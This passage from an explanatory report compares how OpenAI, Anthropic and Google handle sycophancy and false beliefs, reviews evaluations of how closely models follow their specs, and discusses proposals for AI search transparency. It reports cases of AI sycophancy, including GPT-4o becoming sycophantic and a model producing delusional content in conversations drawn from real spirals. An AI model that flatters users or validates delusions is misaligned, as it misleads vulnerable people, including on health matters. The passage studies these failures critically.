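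OpenAI's rule on sycophancy applies most directly to queries that seek to confirm a belief. The facts in an answer should stay the same however the user words the question. The assistant may sympathise with the reasons for a belief, but it shouldn't change its position just to agree. OpenAI also tells models to mention uncertainty whenever it should affect what the user does, especially if a mistake could cause physical harm.

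OpenAI added the guidance on delusions, mania and real-world ties in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, such as the one in "why is my medicine poisoning me?"

Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement. It wants Claude to offer balanced perspectives "where relevant" and to respect people's right to reach their own conclusions. But it tells Claude not to give "empty validation", and describes deliberately vague answers that placate people or avoid controversy as "epistemic cowardice". It also treats selective emphasis that creates a false impression as deception, even if every statement is true, as when an answer lists real side effects without saying how rare they are.

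Google's help pages take a narrower approach, with the aim, mentioned earlier, that AI Mode should not take sides on disputed topics.

### Whether models follow the rules

OpenAI describes its rules as a target, usually up to three months ahead of how its models behave. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested six models on 596 short conversations covering 225 points in the rules. GPT-5 Thinking graded every reply, including its own, five times on a scale from 1 to 7. A reply counted as compliant if its median grade was 6 or 7.

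GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. The improvement on GPT-4o is too large to be chance, but the two-point difference between the newer models could easily be due to chance. Guo and Wolfe acknowledge that part of the improvement may reflect changes to the rules since OpenAI trained the older models.

These scores provide little evidence about harmful beliefs. The test has fewer than three conversations per point, too few to measure any one rule precisely. It uses simple everyday requests and doesn't yet include longer conversations, where delusional spirals develop. In the test by Moore and colleagues, which used excerpts from real spirals, GPT-5.4 still produced delusional content in about one reply in six. An assistant can therefore average 87% and still do much worse in the conversations where failure is most dangerous.

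*SpecEval* (2025), a study by outside researchers, tested whether 16 models followed their developers' own rules. Claude 3.7 Sonnet complied 84% of the time and GPT-4.1 79%, with GPT-4.1 scoring lower on avoiding political manipulation and on regulated advice, including medical advice. OpenAI's models did better than Anthropic's at presenting varied political opinions. Because each model was tested against its own developer's rules, the totals don't show which company's models behave better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 are also now old.

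GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* finds "significant gaps" in the public evidence that models follow their rules, though companies publish some test results and accounts of failures, including OpenAI's explanation of how GPT-4o became sycophantic. A more useful test for harmful beliefs would give a model the same false claim in neutral, frightened and insistent wording, early and late in a conversation, and check whether the facts in its answers changed.

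### Proposals for AI search

Aral and colleagues propose that companies link every important claim in an answer to the passage that supports it, mark claims on which reputable sources disagree, and set targets for the variety of reliable sources.

Links to exact passages would make a correction easier to check, but they can't show what an answer has left out, and few people open links. Marks on contested claims would stop a summary from hiding a real dispute. Aral and colleagues write that such marks reduce overreliance, but the experiment they cite, by Spatharioti and colleagues, tested highlighting of possible errors. Marking disagreement between sources could have a different effect. If a company used these marks too freely, the vaccine claim would look as disputed as the tax question.

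Targets for source variety have a similar weakness, because ten different sites can repeat one view. These targets would probably do more to help small publishers than to challenge a harmful belief. An assistant also cannot use a badge or target to determine whether someone's neighbours are spying on them.

The team also proposes that governments set a minimum number of varied source links, visible without scrolling, for answers about public health, civic information and emergencies. That could put the health service page in view for the person with the medicine. The team also wants large companies to publish audited reports, with figures for each topic, on how often AI answers appear, how many of their claims lack support, and what users complain about. Such reports would have revealed the change in Google's Covid answers without an outside audit.

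Existing law could support this reporting. Aral and colleagues point to transparency provisions in the European Union's AI Act and in British and Australian rules for digital platforms. They describe the AI Act as covering matters such as training data summaries and copyright compliance. Those duties concern what companies disclose about their models, so companies still choose whether to show an opposing view, a correction or a statement of uncertainty.
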